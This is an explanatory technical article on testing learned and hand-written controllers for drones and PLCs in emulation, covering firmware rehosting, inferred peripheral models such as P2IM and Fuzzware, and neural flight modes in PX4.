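# Testing AI controllers of drones and PLCs with learned device models in place of the hardware

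## What has to be replaced before a controller can run without its device?

A controller is a program that reads sensors and sets actuators to make a machine do what its operators intend, such as keeping a drone level or the liquid in a tank at the right depth. In small machines it runs on a microcontroller, a single chip with a processor, memory and input/output circuits. In factories and waterworks it usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer for industrial machinery. Engineers still write most controllers by hand. A learned controller is trained instead, and is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into actuator commands.

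The controller shares its chip with a lot of other software. *P2IM* (Feng, Mera and Lu, 2019) lists what a drone's firmware (all of its software) contains: drivers for all the onboard hardware units, a small real-time operating system or a vendor's library, and the flight controller among other application code. All of it is written for one particular circuit board. When such firmware runs on an ordinary computer, in an emulator that imitates only the processor, it often hangs or crashes because the hardware it reads from is missing.

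Security researchers and roboticists have both developed software replacements for hardware, mostly independently of each other. Security researchers write or infer software that stands in for a chip's input/output circuits, so they can search firmware for bugs on a server. Roboticists model motors, sensors and whole machines so they can train and test controllers in simulation. Testing whether a learned controller is safe without its device requires techniques from both fields.

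### The path of one sensor reading

Suppose a gust rolls a drone to one side. The gyroscope, a separate chip on the circuit board, measures how fast the airframe is rotating and stores the result as an integer. If 16 bits cover a range of ±2,000 degrees per second, a roll of 100 degrees per second is stored as 1,638. That number travels over a bus (a few wires between chips) to a bus interface inside the microcontroller. The interface is a peripheral, a hardware unit the processor uses to communicate with the outside. The processor accesses the peripheral through registers, which are memory addresses connected to hardware instead of storage.

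From here on, software handles the reading. A driver fetches the number from a register and converts it back to degrees per second. A state estimator combines it with other sensors' readings to estimate the drone's attitude and motion. The controller compares that estimate with the attitude the pilot has commanded and computes a correction, which the firmware divides among the motors. Another driver writes one number per motor into the registers of a timer. The timer produces pulses, the power electronics turn the pulses into current, and the propellers speed up or slow down. This changes the airframe's rotation, and the gyroscope measures the new rate. Many flight controllers repeat this loop a thousand times a second or more.

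Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's commands affect its next sensor readings. A PLC also works in a closed loop, repeating a fixed sequence of steps called the scan cycle. It copies all its inputs into a table in memory, runs the control program on that table, then copies the results to its outputs. In a waterworks, the input might be a tank's level and the output a switch for a pump. The level would rise slowly over many scans before the program turned the pump off.

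### Registers, interrupts and direct memory access

A gyroscope and a bus interface are both called peripherals, but replacing them poses different problems. In *Toward the Analysis of Embedded Firmware through Automated Re-hosting*, Gustafson, Muench and colleagues distinguish the processor core, the on-chip peripherals (timers, serial ports, bus interfaces) and the external peripherals (sensors, actuators and other circuitry on the board). Firmware reaches the external peripherals only through the on-chip ones. A single line of source code may fetch a gyroscope reading, but the compiled code performs a long series of register accesses in which the sensor's data is hard to pick out.

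*Reactive Peripheral Modeling for Faithful Firmware Rehosting* (Wang, Hofhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes three broad types of register by their use. Firmware writes to control registers to configure a peripheral, reads status registers to check its state, and moves data through data registers. *IoT Firmware Emulation and Its Security Application in Fuzzing* (Zhou, Shen and Liu, 2025) reproduces a short function from real firmware that uses status and data registers to receive one byte from a serial port. The function loops until a status bit shows that a byte has arrived, reads the data register, then checks another status bit for a transmission error.

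In ordinary memory, that first status bit would never change, so the loop would never end. Feng and colleagues describe a worse outcome with an analogue-to-digital converter, the peripheral that turns a voltage into a number. If the emulator fails to set the converter's "ready" bit, the firmware may eventually give up and skip the reading, along with every later operation that depends on it. The firmware doesn't crash, so the tester may not notice that part of the program was never tested.

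Constantly checking status bits wastes processor time, so peripherals can also raise interrupts, signals that make the processor stop and handle an event. For larger transfers, some use direct memory access (DMA), which moves data to or from memory without the processor. Registers, interrupts and DMA depend on one another. In a Bluetooth radio driver that Wang and colleagues analyze, the interrupt handler reads the status registers to find out which event occurred, then processes a packet that DMA should already have placed in memory. If an emulator raises the interrupt at a random moment, the handler reads a status that does not match the interrupt or processes stale data.

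### Why testers want to drop the device

Much of the demand for running controllers without their devices comes from fuzzing, which means running a program on an enormous number of generated inputs and watching for faults. A fuzzer usually uses coverage, the share of the program's code that its tests have executed, as its guide. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and mutates them further. A physical device allows only one run at a time, restarting it takes time, and hundreds of identical devices cost money. Microcontrollers are also slow, with clocks in the hundreds of megahertz at best, and Zhou and colleagues note that they mostly lack the memory protection that makes a faulty desktop program stop. A bug can therefore corrupt memory on the real chip without any visible sign, whereas an emulator can check every memory access.

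The alternative to testing on the hardware is rehosting, which *SoK*, a 2021 survey by Fasano, Ballo and colleagues, defines as running firmware in a virtual environment that reproduces enough of its hardware for a given analysis. The tester can then inspect or alter any part of the system's state, repeat a run exactly, copy the system cheaply and throw it away afterwards. Being able to throw the system away matters more for controllers than for most software, because a real drone that fails a test may hit someone, and no operator will let testers fuzz a running chemical plant.

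Emulating all the hardware would require models of thousands of different peripherals. Fasano and colleagues counted 14,715 distinct peripherals in machine-readable descriptions of 2,574 embedded systems. They then simulated an engineer who works through randomly chosen embedded Linux systems and models each peripheral the first time it appears. After 194 systems, the next one still needed about eleven new models on average. Emulators that nominally support a chip often cover only part of it. According to Zhou and colleagues, QEMU, the most widely used open-source emulator, lists one popular microcontroller as supported but implements only six of its more than 20 on-chip peripherals.

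### Forwarding each access to the real hardware

An older approach keeps the device but runs its firmware elsewhere. *Avatar* (Zaddach, Bruno and colleagues, 2014) ran the instructions in an emulator on a PC and sent memory accesses over a debugging link to the real device, which performed them and returned the values. Interrupts were sent from the device to the emulator. This approach required no peripheral models because it used the real peripherals.

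Forwarding memory accesses to the device slowed Avatar to about five accesses per second over a 38,400-baud serial link. Zaddach and colleagues report tens of instructions per second in one passage and five in another, while a microcontroller normally executes millions. Code with a deadline, such as memory initialisation or a check on a timer's accuracy, could fail. Much of the traffic was avoidable, though. Of the 69,784 accesses made by a hard disk's bootloader, 64,073 went to code, stack and ordinary data, which the emulator can hold itself. The remaining 5,711 had to reach the hardware, which would take 19 minutes at five per second.

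In *SURROGATES*, Koscher, Kohno and Molnar (2015) sped up the link with a custom low-latency hardware bridge between the PC's internal bus and the device. They had found that a USB connection could carry at most 500 operations a second. The bridge reached about 16,000 reads and 17,000 writes a second, which they compared with Avatar's five operations a second. The bridge's speed is near real time for many devices, but a flight controller could still need more. For example, a driver that fetches 14 bytes per sample, with one status read and one data read for each byte, makes 28,000 reads a second at a thousand samples a second.

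Even with a faster link, each run still occupies one physical device, and a forwarded write to a motor's timer turns a real motor. Forwarding is still useful for close inspection. Avatar's successor, avatar2, coordinates emulators, physical devices and analysis programs within one framework (Olivier, Muench and Francillon, 2024). For large-scale testing, Koscher and colleagues proposed in 2015, as future work, to learn approximate models of the hardware, search for bugs on the models in parallel, and check the candidates on the real device.

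### Four places where software can take over

Software can replace hardware at several points along the path a gyroscope reading takes to the controller. A peripheral model answers register reads and raises interrupts in place of a peripheral. A physical model computes how the actuators move the machine and what the sensors then measure. The term "device model" covers both.

| Where software takes over | What still runs | What goes untested |
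|---|---|---|
| The register | The whole firmware, drivers included | The hardware and its exact timing |
| The driver or library function | Operating system, estimator, controller | Register handling, interrupt handlers, DMA set-up |
| The message between software modules | The modules that receive the message | Everything that produces it, such as drivers and unit conversion |
| The physical world | The whole firmware, on its own board | The real sensors, actuators and machine |

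Replacing the device at the register level lets the most controller code run, but it also requires the model to reproduce the most hardware detail. For the gyroscope, the model has to imitate both the bus interface and the sensor behind it, including the identity number that many drivers check at start-up. According to Wang and colleagues, existing tools commonly answer register reads with values that are fuzzed, chosen by rules of thumb or inferred from the firmware's code, and they raise interrupts at random or at regular intervals. This can work for simple peripherals but works less well where timing matters or several peripherals have to agree. Even a perfect peripheral model would not make the timing accurate, because none of the emulators in Zhou and colleagues' review reproduces the processor cycle by cycle.

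Many chip vendors supply a hardware abstraction layer, a library whose functions hide the registers. An emulator can intercept calls to these functions and return the results itself. *EmbedFuzz* (2024) points out that the application code above the layer is unaffected, so its logic runs as before. The tester has to find these functions in the compiled firmware and write replacements by hand. Some firmware has no such layer, or has application code that bypasses it.

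Replacing a driver function instead of the registers it reads can also hide bugs in the driver. Suppose the gyroscope's driver has a sign error on one axis. A register model returns the raw count, so the driver still runs and its error reaches the motors, where a test can catch it. A replacement for the function that reports the rotation rate bypasses the faulty code and returns the correct rate, so the test can't catch the error.

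Above the registers, autopilot software typically consists of modules that exchange messages, such as the current rotation rate. A simulator can publish these messages in the driver's place, and the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot have simulation modes that feed in readings at this level. The equivalent in a PLC is to write directly into the input table before each scan. The tester can then compile the control code for a desktop computer and connect it to a simulated machine, which is called software-in-the-loop testing. This is cheap and quick, but it omits the drivers, late or corrupted samples, the chip's scheduling and the machine code that the device executes.

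Hardware-in-the-loop testing keeps the controller board and simulates only the machine around it. If the simulator drives the board's real input pins, all the firmware runs at its normal speed. If the simulator sends its readings as messages instead, they bypass the drivers. Simulating the machine removes the danger of spinning propellers, but each run still needs a board and cannot go faster than real time. Security researchers, including Fasano and colleagues, also use "hardware-in-the-loop" for forwarding, in which the firmware runs in an emulator but uses real peripherals.

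Substitution at the register, function or message level determines only where values enter the firmware, so the tester still needs a source for them. A fuzzer can generate the values or a recording can supply them, but then the controller's commands have no effect on its next reading. Tests of this kind still find many memory errors. Oscillation, overshoot and slow drift towards a limit arise from the feedback loop between the controller and the physical system, so finding them also requires a model of that system.

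### Firmware that runs and controllers that behave

Most rehosting research has aimed to keep firmware running without its hardware. Gustafson and colleagues call their goal "survivable execution", meaning that the firmware executes the same regions of code as it would with its hardware present, without faulting or stalling. Feng and colleagues require only that the values from a modelled peripheral pass the firmware's internal checks, even if they differ from what the real peripheral would produce. They explicitly distinguish this kind of analysis from testing functional correctness.

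Even this modest goal is hard to reach. In *SoK*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2026) tried existing tools on 4,571 real firmware images. For tools that combine emulation with fuzzing, they counted emulation as working if the firmware got through its first three million basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) on each of three fixed inputs. At least one tool could fuzz 1,580 of the images, or 34.5%. Average coverage among these was about 10%, and most of the crashes Li and colleagues examined came from the emulation, not the firmware.

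None of these measures would detect a gyroscope model that always reports a rotation rate of zero. The model supplies the right identity number and sets the ready bit, so the driver accepts it and the flight code can run for days. But the controller receives the readings of a drone that never rotates, whatever its motors do, so the run can't show whether the drone recovers from a gust.

An inaccurate device model can produce a false alarm, which is a fault that the real device would not show, or hide a fault that the real device has. Low-fidelity rehosting tends to produce false alarms. According to *DyMA-Fuzz* (2026), it generally lets firmware take every path possible on the hardware, along with others that are not. This is tolerable when looking for bugs, because checking the extra crashes on the device takes time but weeds them out. Covering every path is not enough when testing a controller,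 because a run may go through every branch of the flight code without meeting the one sequence of readings, perhaps from vibration at a particular frequency, that makes the controller unstable.

Fidelity, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches the device's, has to be judged for each particular test. Fasano and colleagues found no formal definition of it in the rehosting literature and no large-scale evaluation, and they consider measuring it in the general case an unsolvable problem. Code coverage is a poor substitute, especially for a learned controller. A plain feedforward network runs nearly the same instructions on every input, because its behaviour depends on its weights rather than on branches in the code. A single sensor reading can therefore bring coverage of that code close to 100% while all other readings remain untested.

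## How do neural-network controllers run on drone autopilots and PLCs?

The PX4 autopilot normally flies a multicopter with a chain of hand-written controllers. The first computes a desired velocity from the difference between the drone's position and its target. The next turns the velocity error into a desired attitude, and further stages compute a rotation rate and a torque. The last step, control allocation, divides the thrust and torque among the motors. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg et al., 2025) replaces the whole chain with one small neural network and keeps the rest of the firmware, including the drivers and the state estimator.

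### From 15 inputs to four motor commands

The module's documentation, PX4's *Neural Networks*, lists the network's 15 inputs in order. Three give the distance to the target position along each axis, six describe the drone's attitude, three give its velocity and three give its rotation rate. The six attitude numbers are the first two rows of a rotation matrix, a three-by-three table that relates the drone's axes to those of the ground. The third row can be calculated from the other two, so the network does not need it.

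Each of the 64 units in the first hidden layer multiplies each of the 15 inputs by a learned weight, adds the products and a learned constant, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The 32 units of the second hidden layer do the same with those 64 results. Four output units then combine the 32 results into one command per motor. If every unit has a constant, as is usual, the network has 3,136 weights and 100 constants, which take up about 13 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers.

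Hegre and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. The reward depended on position and attitude errors, speed, and how large and abrupt the motor commands were. To match the simulated drone to the real one, they weighed the real drone, estimated its moments of inertia from a CAD model and calculated the propellers' thrust from the motor speed at hover. They chose one time constant for the motors' lag in both speeding up and slowing down, and did not learn a motor model from measurements.

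The trained network starts out as a file for PyTorch, a desktop machine-learning library. A script converts the file to the format of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a library that runs networks on microcontrollers, and a second command turns the result into a C array, a long list of bytes in source code. The compiler builds this array into the firmware, so anyone who rehosts the firmware image also gets the network's weights.

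In nearly all the earlier work on neural flight controllers that Hegre and colleagues review, the network ran on a laptop or a powerful companion computer. In some designs, that computer sent the autopilot only a thrust and a rotation rate to follow. But in 2019, researchers at Boston University flew a quadcopter with Neuroflight, open-source firmware that ran a neural network on the flight controller's own chip. The network controlled only the rotation rate.

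### Nine per cent of the control cycle

The neural module runs each time PX4 publishes a new rotation rate. On the board that Hegre and colleagues used, which has a 460 MHz processor and one megabyte of memory, this happened 650 times a second, or once every 1,538 microseconds. Computing the network's output took about 93.4 microseconds. The whole loop, including preparing the inputs and converting the outputs, took 137.6 microseconds, or about 9% of each cycle, leaving the rest for the estimator, the drivers and other tasks. Both times are single approximate figures, so they don't show the longest time the loop can take, which determines whether it can miss a deadline.

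In the flight test, a 1.2 kg quadcopter took off under the ordinary controllers, switched to the network in mid-air, followed a square path and switched back to land. Its position and attitude came from an external motion-capture system, so the test did not show how the network performs with the less accurate estimates of a drone that relies on satellite navigation. Position and velocity largely matched a simulation of the same mission. The motor commands differed more, which Hegre and colleagues attribute to inaccurate motor time constants in the simulator. They propose measuring the constants on a test bench.

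Feedback can explain why the path matched even though the motor commands did not. If a real motor responds more slowly than the simulated one, the drone drifts slightly, and the network receives a larger error and changes its commands until the drone is back on course. On a gentle path, this correction hides most of the motor model's error. A sharper manoeuvre leaves less time for correction. Hegre and colleagues compared only the square path, using plots without a numerical measure of error.

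### Experimental status in the official releases

The mode is now part of the official PX4 software. The release notes for version 1.17 describe it as experimental, intended for research and bench testing, and "not a replacement for the production controller stack". PX4 (2026) listed 1.17.0 as the latest stable release at a developers' call on 20 May. The pilot selects the network as a separate flight mode and can return to the classical controllers at any time.

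PX4 version 1.18, which is now also stable, has a second neural controller. According to PX4's *RAPTOR*, this network has 2,084 parameters and has flown quadcopters weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms without retraining. The controller loads its weights from an SD card, so two drones with identical firmware can fly differently. A tester who rehosts the firmware therefore also needs the card's contents and a working model of the card interface. PX4's *Neural Network Control* labels both modules experimental. ArduPilot is much further behind. A community project described in *Experimental Onboard Neural Net* had trained a network inside ArduPilot's desktop simulation to compute XOR, a textbook exercise with two binary inputs.

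### Networks inside and beside the scan cycle

Neural networks are harder to run on PLCs than on drone autopilots. Many PLCs run a vendor's proprietary operating system, or none at all, and do not accept ordinary compiled programs. Engineers program them in special-purpose languages from IEC 61131-3, an international standard on which most deployed PLCs are based, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026). In *ICSML*, Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos (2022) got around the restriction by writing the network in one of these languages, Structured Text, which resembles Pascal. The engineer trains the network on a desktop computer, exports its weights to binary files, and rebuilds the layers in Structured Text. The network then runs as part of the PLC's program, after the PLC reads its inputs and before it writes its outputs.

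The language forbids recursion and cannot reserve memory while the program runs, so the engineer must fix every array's size in advance. By default, it also copies whatever a program passes to a function. Doumanidis and colleagues estimate that the copied weights and constants for one layer of 512 units take up about two megabytes, which might overflow a PLC with four megabytes of memory. ICSML avoids this copying by passing the addresses of the weights. The smallest PLC that Doumanidis and colleagues list has two kilobytes of memory, too little for PX4's network, while others have hundreds of megabytes.

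Drone autopilots and PLCs differ more in how fast they run a network. On a commercial PLC with a 600 MHz processor, each extra layer of 64 units added about 1.09 milliseconds. Such a layer needs 4,096 multiplications, about a third more than PX4's entire network, but took nearly 12 times as long to run. Roughly half of that time was overhead from the profiler used to measure it. Doumanidis and colleagues attribute much of the rest to PLC compilers, which favour predictability over speed, and to the lack of optimised mathematical libraries. A millisecond per layer hardly matters in a plant with a scan cycle of 100 milliseconds, but a PLC that controls a robot may have to respond within a few milliseconds.

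Doumanidis and colleagues tried two ways of fitting larger networks into a PLC's scan cycle. The first stores the weights as integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. With 8-bit integers, a layer of 512 units needed about 75% less memory and 60% less time. The second splits the calculation over several scans. With this method and a 90-millisecond scan cycle, a network based on MobileNet, an image-recognition design, took 13 scans, or 1.17 seconds, to produce its output.

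A manufacturer can instead build the network's runtime into the control system. Beckhoff, which makes controllers based on industrial PCs, has offered this since 2019. Mühlbauer's *Real-time ML in control technology* gives a response time below 100 microseconds for small networks. The PLC program can call these networks directly, or a separate cyclic task can run them. For larger networks, Beckhoff's *TwinCAT Machine Learning offers further inference engine* (2021) describes another engine that accepts practically any model but runs in a separate process, in "near real time". This engine may not return an answer within the same scan, so the PLC program needs a rule for what to do until the answer arrives.

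### Commanding, tuning and advising

Networks in the same position in the software can have different amounts of control over the machine. PX4's network commands the motors directly, so any error in its output reaches the propellers. Other networks adjust the settings of a classical controller, a use that Doumanidis and colleagues mention in passing. In a PLC, the classical controller is often a PID controller, a standard formula that computes a correction from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A bad setting can still make the plant oscillate, but engineers can read the formula and restrict the settings to a safe range. A network that only advises can cause harm by failing to warn an operator or by giving a false warning that the operator acts on.

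The network in *ICSML*'s worked example is advisory. A PLC ran part of a simulated desalination plant, using PID controllers to set the flow of steam every 100 milliseconds. Alongside them, a network took the last 20 seconds of two sensor readings (400 numbers) and classified them as normal operation or an attack. It classified about 94% of the test samples correctly, and in one trial it detected an attack 50 scans after the attack began. The plant's average output stayed at 19.18 tons a minute when the network was added, which is good evidence that the network did not disturb the PID controllers, though the example doesn't show how a network would behave in their place.

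Doumanidis and colleagues expect neural networks to move into PLC control logic, and Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3* describes its engine as fast enough even for motion control. But the benefits Beckhoff lists are maintenance, process optimisation and anomaly detection. Edge Impulse's *AI for Industrial Control Systems*, which announced support for PLCs, also uses anomaly detection as its example. In October 2026, *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* still described the usual PLC as carrying out a largely fixed task once engineers have tuned it after installation. Drones are therefore the better-documented case of direct control by a neural network.

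### Faults that leave the program running

A fault in a hand-written controller is often in a specific place in the code, such as a line with a wrong sign. A network's weights can produce a bad command for some combination of speed and tilt even when every line of code is correct. Running more simulations helps, but only to a limited extent. *Mission Analysis*, a European Space Agency page on networks for spacecraft trajectories, warns that random simulations test a finite set of points and leave the inputs between them unassessed. It calls this critical because small, specially chosen changes to an input can make a network fail unexpectedly.

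Faults can also lie in the **scaling and conversion** code around the network. PX4 measures positions along axes that point north, east and down, while the simulator used for training has axes that point east, north and up. Without conversion, a target one metre above the drone would be passed to the network as one metre below, and the drone would descend. The network's commands represent forces, which PX4 has to turn into motor commands using a thrust coefficient. Thrust grows roughly with the square of propeller speed. A coefficient set 20% too high would give about 17% less thrust than the network commanded.

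PX4's developers have found faults of this kind. According to the notes on PX4's development branch, the network's lowest command used to stop a motor instead of leaving it idling, and its highest command went past full scale. The fix also added the module's first unit tests, after the module had already appeared in a stable release. PX4 lists these changes as not included in version 1.18.

The number format can also cause errors without stopping the program. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and it spreads through later calculations. Before another correction in the development branch, a non-finite output from the network stopped one motor, and a quadcopter cannot normally stay level on three. The module now reports a fault instead. It also rejects networks with the wrong number of inputs or outputs. Integer weights cause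 smaller errors, because rounding shifts every output slightly. Doumanidis and colleagues say that the loss of accuracy can be kept acceptable, but their integer benchmark covers only memory and speed. They did observe rounding by the PLC's analogue-to-digital converter, which turned smooth simulated readings into visible steps. They recommend recording training data on the PLC itself so that the network learns from readings with the same distortion.

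**Timing** faults depend on hardware that a desktop test leaves out. A delay of 13 scans may be harmless for an alarm, but a network that set a valve from readings more than a second old could make a fast process oscillate. PX4's development version now checks the age of the position, attitude and rotation-rate data in every cycle. According to PX4's *Neural Network Module*, the code measures the network's running time with one timer on the flight controller and another in software-in-the-loop tests, where the result reflects the desktop computer's speed. The RAPTOR instructions set a maximum gyroscope rate of 250 Hz for simulation, while the real boards were tested at 400 Hz.

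Tests in simulation can also miss the **fallback logic**, the code that takes over when expected data doesn't arrive. If RAPTOR receives no new target for 200 milliseconds, it adopts the drone's current position and orientation as its target, with zero velocity. A simulator that delivers every message on time never triggers this code, although PX4's documentation describes the delivery of targets over a radio link as unreliable. Other protections in the autopilot may not apply to a neural controller. PX4's notes for version 1.18 describe new checks for invalid thrust and torque values in the control allocator, but the original neural mode switches the allocator off and writes directly to the motors. For first flights with RAPTOR, PX4 recommends a spring-loaded switch that returns the drone to a classical controller as soon as the pilot lets go.

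## How can firmware run on register values inferred from its own code?

Before a learned controller can compute its first command in an emulator, the firmware around it has to start up, configure its peripherals and get past every check of a status bit. The code for these checks can show which values will pass them. For example, if the code loops until the second bit of a register is one, an emulator can end the loop by returning a one there, without knowing what hardware the register belongs to. P2IM (Feng et al., 2020) builds peripheral models from clues of this kind. It needs only the compiled firmware, whereas an earlier system, PRETENDER, needed recordings of the real hardware.

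Feng and colleagues call their goal "processor-peripheral interface equivalence". The emulator has to affect the firmware's execution as the real registers and interrupts would, but it doesn't have to model the circuits behind them. In practice, they count the goal as met if the firmware never crashes, stalls or skips an operation because of a peripheral.

An engineer has to write part of the model once for each processor family, describing where the registers lie in memory and how firmware typically uses them. Feng and colleagues did this for ARM Cortex-M, the most popular family for such devices. P2IM works out the rest while the firmware runs: which registers this firmware uses, what type each one is, and which values keep the program going.

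### Recognising registers by how the firmware uses them

| Register type | Pattern that identifies it | What a read returns | What a write does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The firmware reads it, changes some bits and writes it back | The last value written, or zero if there is none | Stores the value |
| Status | The firmware reads it and then branches on the value, often in a loop | A value that P2IM finds by trial | Nothing |
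| Data | The firmware reads it only after checking a status flag, or writes to it before ever reading it | The next word of the fuzzer's input | Nothing |

These patterns follow from how the hardware works. A control register often holds several settings, and the firmware can only write the whole register. To change one setting without disturbing the others, the driver has to read the register first. A few registers mix settings with status flags. P2IM usually classes these as control registers at first, because the firmware configures the device before it checks the flags, and corrects the type when the checks begin.

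Drivers don't always follow the patterns, so P2IM misclassifies some registers. For example, a driver may clear an old error flag before its first status check. Because it writes to the status register before reading it, P2IM classifies the register as a data register. P2IM changes the type to status if the firmware later reads the register repeatedly in a loop. Mistaking a data register for a control register is more harmful, because the fuzzer's input then never reaches the firmware through that register. This happens with some chips that expose several input/output pins through one data register, because a driver has to read, modify and write back the whole register to change one pin.

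### Thirty-three candidates for a status register

A 32-bit status register has more than four billion possible values. P2IM tries only zero and the 32 values with exactly one bit set. This is usually enough because drivers tend to check one flag at a time, but it would fail for a driver that waits for two flags in the same read.

When the firmware reaches a status check that P2IM has not handled before, P2IM saves the state of the emulator and starts 33 copies, each with a different candidate value. Each copy runs until the function that read the register is about to return. P2IM discards the copies that crash or stall. Among the rest, it picks the value that led to the most accesses to data registers, on the assumption that a peripheral in its normal state lets the driver transfer data. It breaks ties at random and records the choice so that the run can be repeated.

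The same register may need different values at different points in the program, so P2IM reuses an inferred value only if the read happens at the same place in the code, after the same chain of function calls and with the same peripheral settings. The drone firmware that Feng and colleagues tested needed 20 such values, and its whole model took a little over five minutes to build. The PLC firmware needed five, and its model took seven seconds.

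P2IM handles interrupts more simply than register values. It keeps a list of the interrupts the firmware has enabled and raises them in rotation, one after every 1,000 basic blocks. Counting blocks instead of seconds makes each run exactly repeatable, but the interrupts then occur regardless of the events that would normally cause them. The drone's firmware used two interrupts, so with both enabled, each would occur about once every 2,000 blocks. If one of them is the timer that starts each control cycle, the length of a cycle depends on how much code runs, not on the clock.

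### One reading from an analogue-to-digital converter

Suppose a PLC program controls the level of a tank, and a 12-bit converter turns the level sensor's voltage into a number from 0 (empty) to 4,095 (full). The driver reads the converter's control register, sets the bit that starts a conversion and writes the result back. P2IM recognises this pattern and stores the value. The driver then reads a second register in a loop, waiting for the "conversion complete" flag. P2IM classes this as a status register and starts its 33 copies. In the simplest case, 32 of them stay in the loop and one goes on to read a third register, which holds the converter's result. P2IM then continues the original run with the value it gave that copy.

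The third register is a data register, because the driver reads it only after the status check. P2IM returns the next word of the fuzzer's input, say 3,900, which the control program converts to a tank level of 95%, and the program switches the pump off. If the driver writes to the pump's output register without reading it first, P2IM classes it as a data register and discards the command. If the driver reads it first to preserve the neighbouring pins, P2IM stores the command as a setting. Either way, the command does not affect the level reading. One scan later, the next word of fuzzer input may be 12, which means a nearly empty tank.

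Feng and colleagues discard writes to data registers because the firmware does not read those values back. This is reasonable for a byte sent out of a serial port, but it breaks a controller's closed loop. Suppose a controller has the sign of its output reversed, so that it would empty the tank when it should fill it. It would receive the same readings as a correct controller and could pass the same test.

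The readings can also be physically impossible. Unless the driver cuts the value down to 12 bits, the fuzzer can supply a reading far above the 12-bit maximum of 4,095. P2IM leaves it to the fuzzer to avoid such inputs. Feng and colleagues add that such inputs are sometimes useful, because an attacker who has taken over a peripheral such as a Wi-Fi radio could send them.

### Seven bugs in ten devices

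Feng and colleagues first ran 70 sample programs, each performing one basic operation, such as receiving a byte or reading a converter, on one of three chips. P2IM ran 55 of them (79%) without a crash, stall or skipped operation. Most failures came from drivers that did not follow the expected patterns or from peripherals that share an interrupt. According to *Fuzzware* (Scharnowski, Bars and colleagues, 2022), a later correction removed four of the programs as invalid, which raised the pass rate to 83%.

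The second test used larger firmware for ten devices, including a quadcopter, a self-balancing robot and a PLC. After 24 hours of fuzzing, P2IM had reached 58.4% of the basic blocks in the drone's firmware, 43.1% in the robot's and 26.1% in the PLC's. Without its models, it reached 8.4%, 2.5% and 3.5%. Some of the remaining code could never run, because firmware often includes libraries that it only partly uses. Other parts run only after checks, such as checksums, that a simple fuzzer rarely passes.

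Fuzzing found seven previously unknown bugs: five in the PLC's firmware, one in a gateway and one in an industrial heat press. They were ordinary programming errors, such as unchecked array indices, integer overflows and writes outside a buffer. The PLC came from a food steriliser, but Feng and colleagues fuzzed a port of its firmware. They compiled the vendor's public source code for the communication software to run on a different processor family.

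P2IM found no bugs in the drone's or the robot's firmware, but this is little evidence that either machine would balance or fly well, because nothing checked the motor commands. The only automatic check was a basic one for forbidden memory accesses, such as writing to program memory. It missed a PLC bug that the fuzzer had triggered. Feng and colleagues later found that bug by hand. The drone used classical PID control, and they mention no learned controller in any of the ten devices.

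To look for false alarms, the researchers took every input that had caused a crash or hang in the emulator and replayed it on the real hardware. All the crashes were genuine, but two hangs in a soldering iron's firmware were not. One came from a data register that P2IM had misclassified as a control register, and the other from DMA, which P2IM does not model. Across the ten devices, P2IM misclassified 28 of the 342 registers that the firmware read. Nineteen of these errors only slowed the fuzzer down, while nine kept it from reaching some of the code. The drone, robot and PLC had no misclassified registers. Replaying inputs this way can't reveal faults that the emulator hides, because they produce no crash or hang to replay.

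Neither P2IM nor any other fuzzer then available accounted for how long an input lasts. The soldering iron and a reflow oven (used to solder circuit boards) have buttons whose function depends on how long the user holds them down. The firmware reads the pin repeatedly, so the fuzzer would have to supply the same value each time to simulate a long press. Controllers pose the same problem more generally. The accumulated error in a PID controller becomes large only if the error keeps the same sign for many readings, and a fuzzer that searches for new code is not specifically guided toward such a sequence.

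Feng and colleagues recommend P2IM for analyses that do not need fully accurate firmware output, such as tracing which code an input can reach. Their recommendation does not cover checking a controller's commands, which requires fully accurate output.

### A separate model for each register access

P2IM gives each register one type and settles on one value for each status check. Scharnowski and colleagues point out two drawbacks, the first of which is wasted input. In their example, a function that receives one byte from a serial port reads at least 12 bytes from registers, but only one of them affects the rest of the program. P2IM avoids some of this waste by handling status and control registers itself, but it still takes a four-byte word from the fuzzer for a data register, even though the driver may keep only one byte.

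The other drawback is that a status value leading to a normal data transfer can prevent the driver's error handling from ever running. In a drone or PLC, that error handling may include the code that reacts to a failed sensor.

Fuzzware separately analyses each instruction that reads a given register. It saves the emulator's state just before the read, then analyses the code that follows by symbolic execution. This treats the register's value as an unknown and follows every branch the unknown could lead to, recording the conditions it must satisfy. The analysis ends when nothing depends on the unknown any longer, when the function returns, or when the value moves to memory outside the function. By default, it also stops after five minutes or 1,000 blocks. Fuzzware then chooses one of five models for that read.

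In the tank example, Fuzzware assigns a constant model to the loop that waits for the "conversion complete" flag. This model always returns the value that ends the loop and uses no fuzzer input. The control register gets a passthrough model, which behaves like ordinary memory. If the driver keeps only the lowest 12 bits of the data register, a bit-extraction model fills those bits from the fuzzer's input and sets the others to zero. If the driver distinguished four fault codes, a set model would use two bits of fuzzer input to choose among them. The fifth model, identity, takes the whole value from the fuzzer and is used when every bit matters or when the analysis can't determine which bits do.

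With bit extraction, the tank's level always lies between 0 and 4,095. But Fuzzware gets this limit only from the driver's code, so a driver that copied the whole register would still receive impossible levels. Scharnowski and colleagues found a false alarm with a similar cause. A radio driver relied on packets being at most 127 bytes long, but Fuzzware supplied lengths of up to 255, causing a crash that would not occur on the real radio.

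In tests on ten chips, each model took about six seconds to build, and the models reduced the amount of fuzzer input by 79% on average and 83% at best. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 95.5%, but this is an estimate for a version that would use the input bit by bit instead of in whole bytes, as the tested version does. Fuzzware also passed all 66 of P2IM's remaining sample programs.

On P2IM's ten devices, it reached an average of about 44% more basic blocks than P2IM in 24 hours. It reached 1,836 of the drone's 2,728 blocks, compared with 1,270 for P2IM. The gain was smaller for the robot (1,296 blocks against 1,158) and not statistically significant for the PLC (603 against 507).

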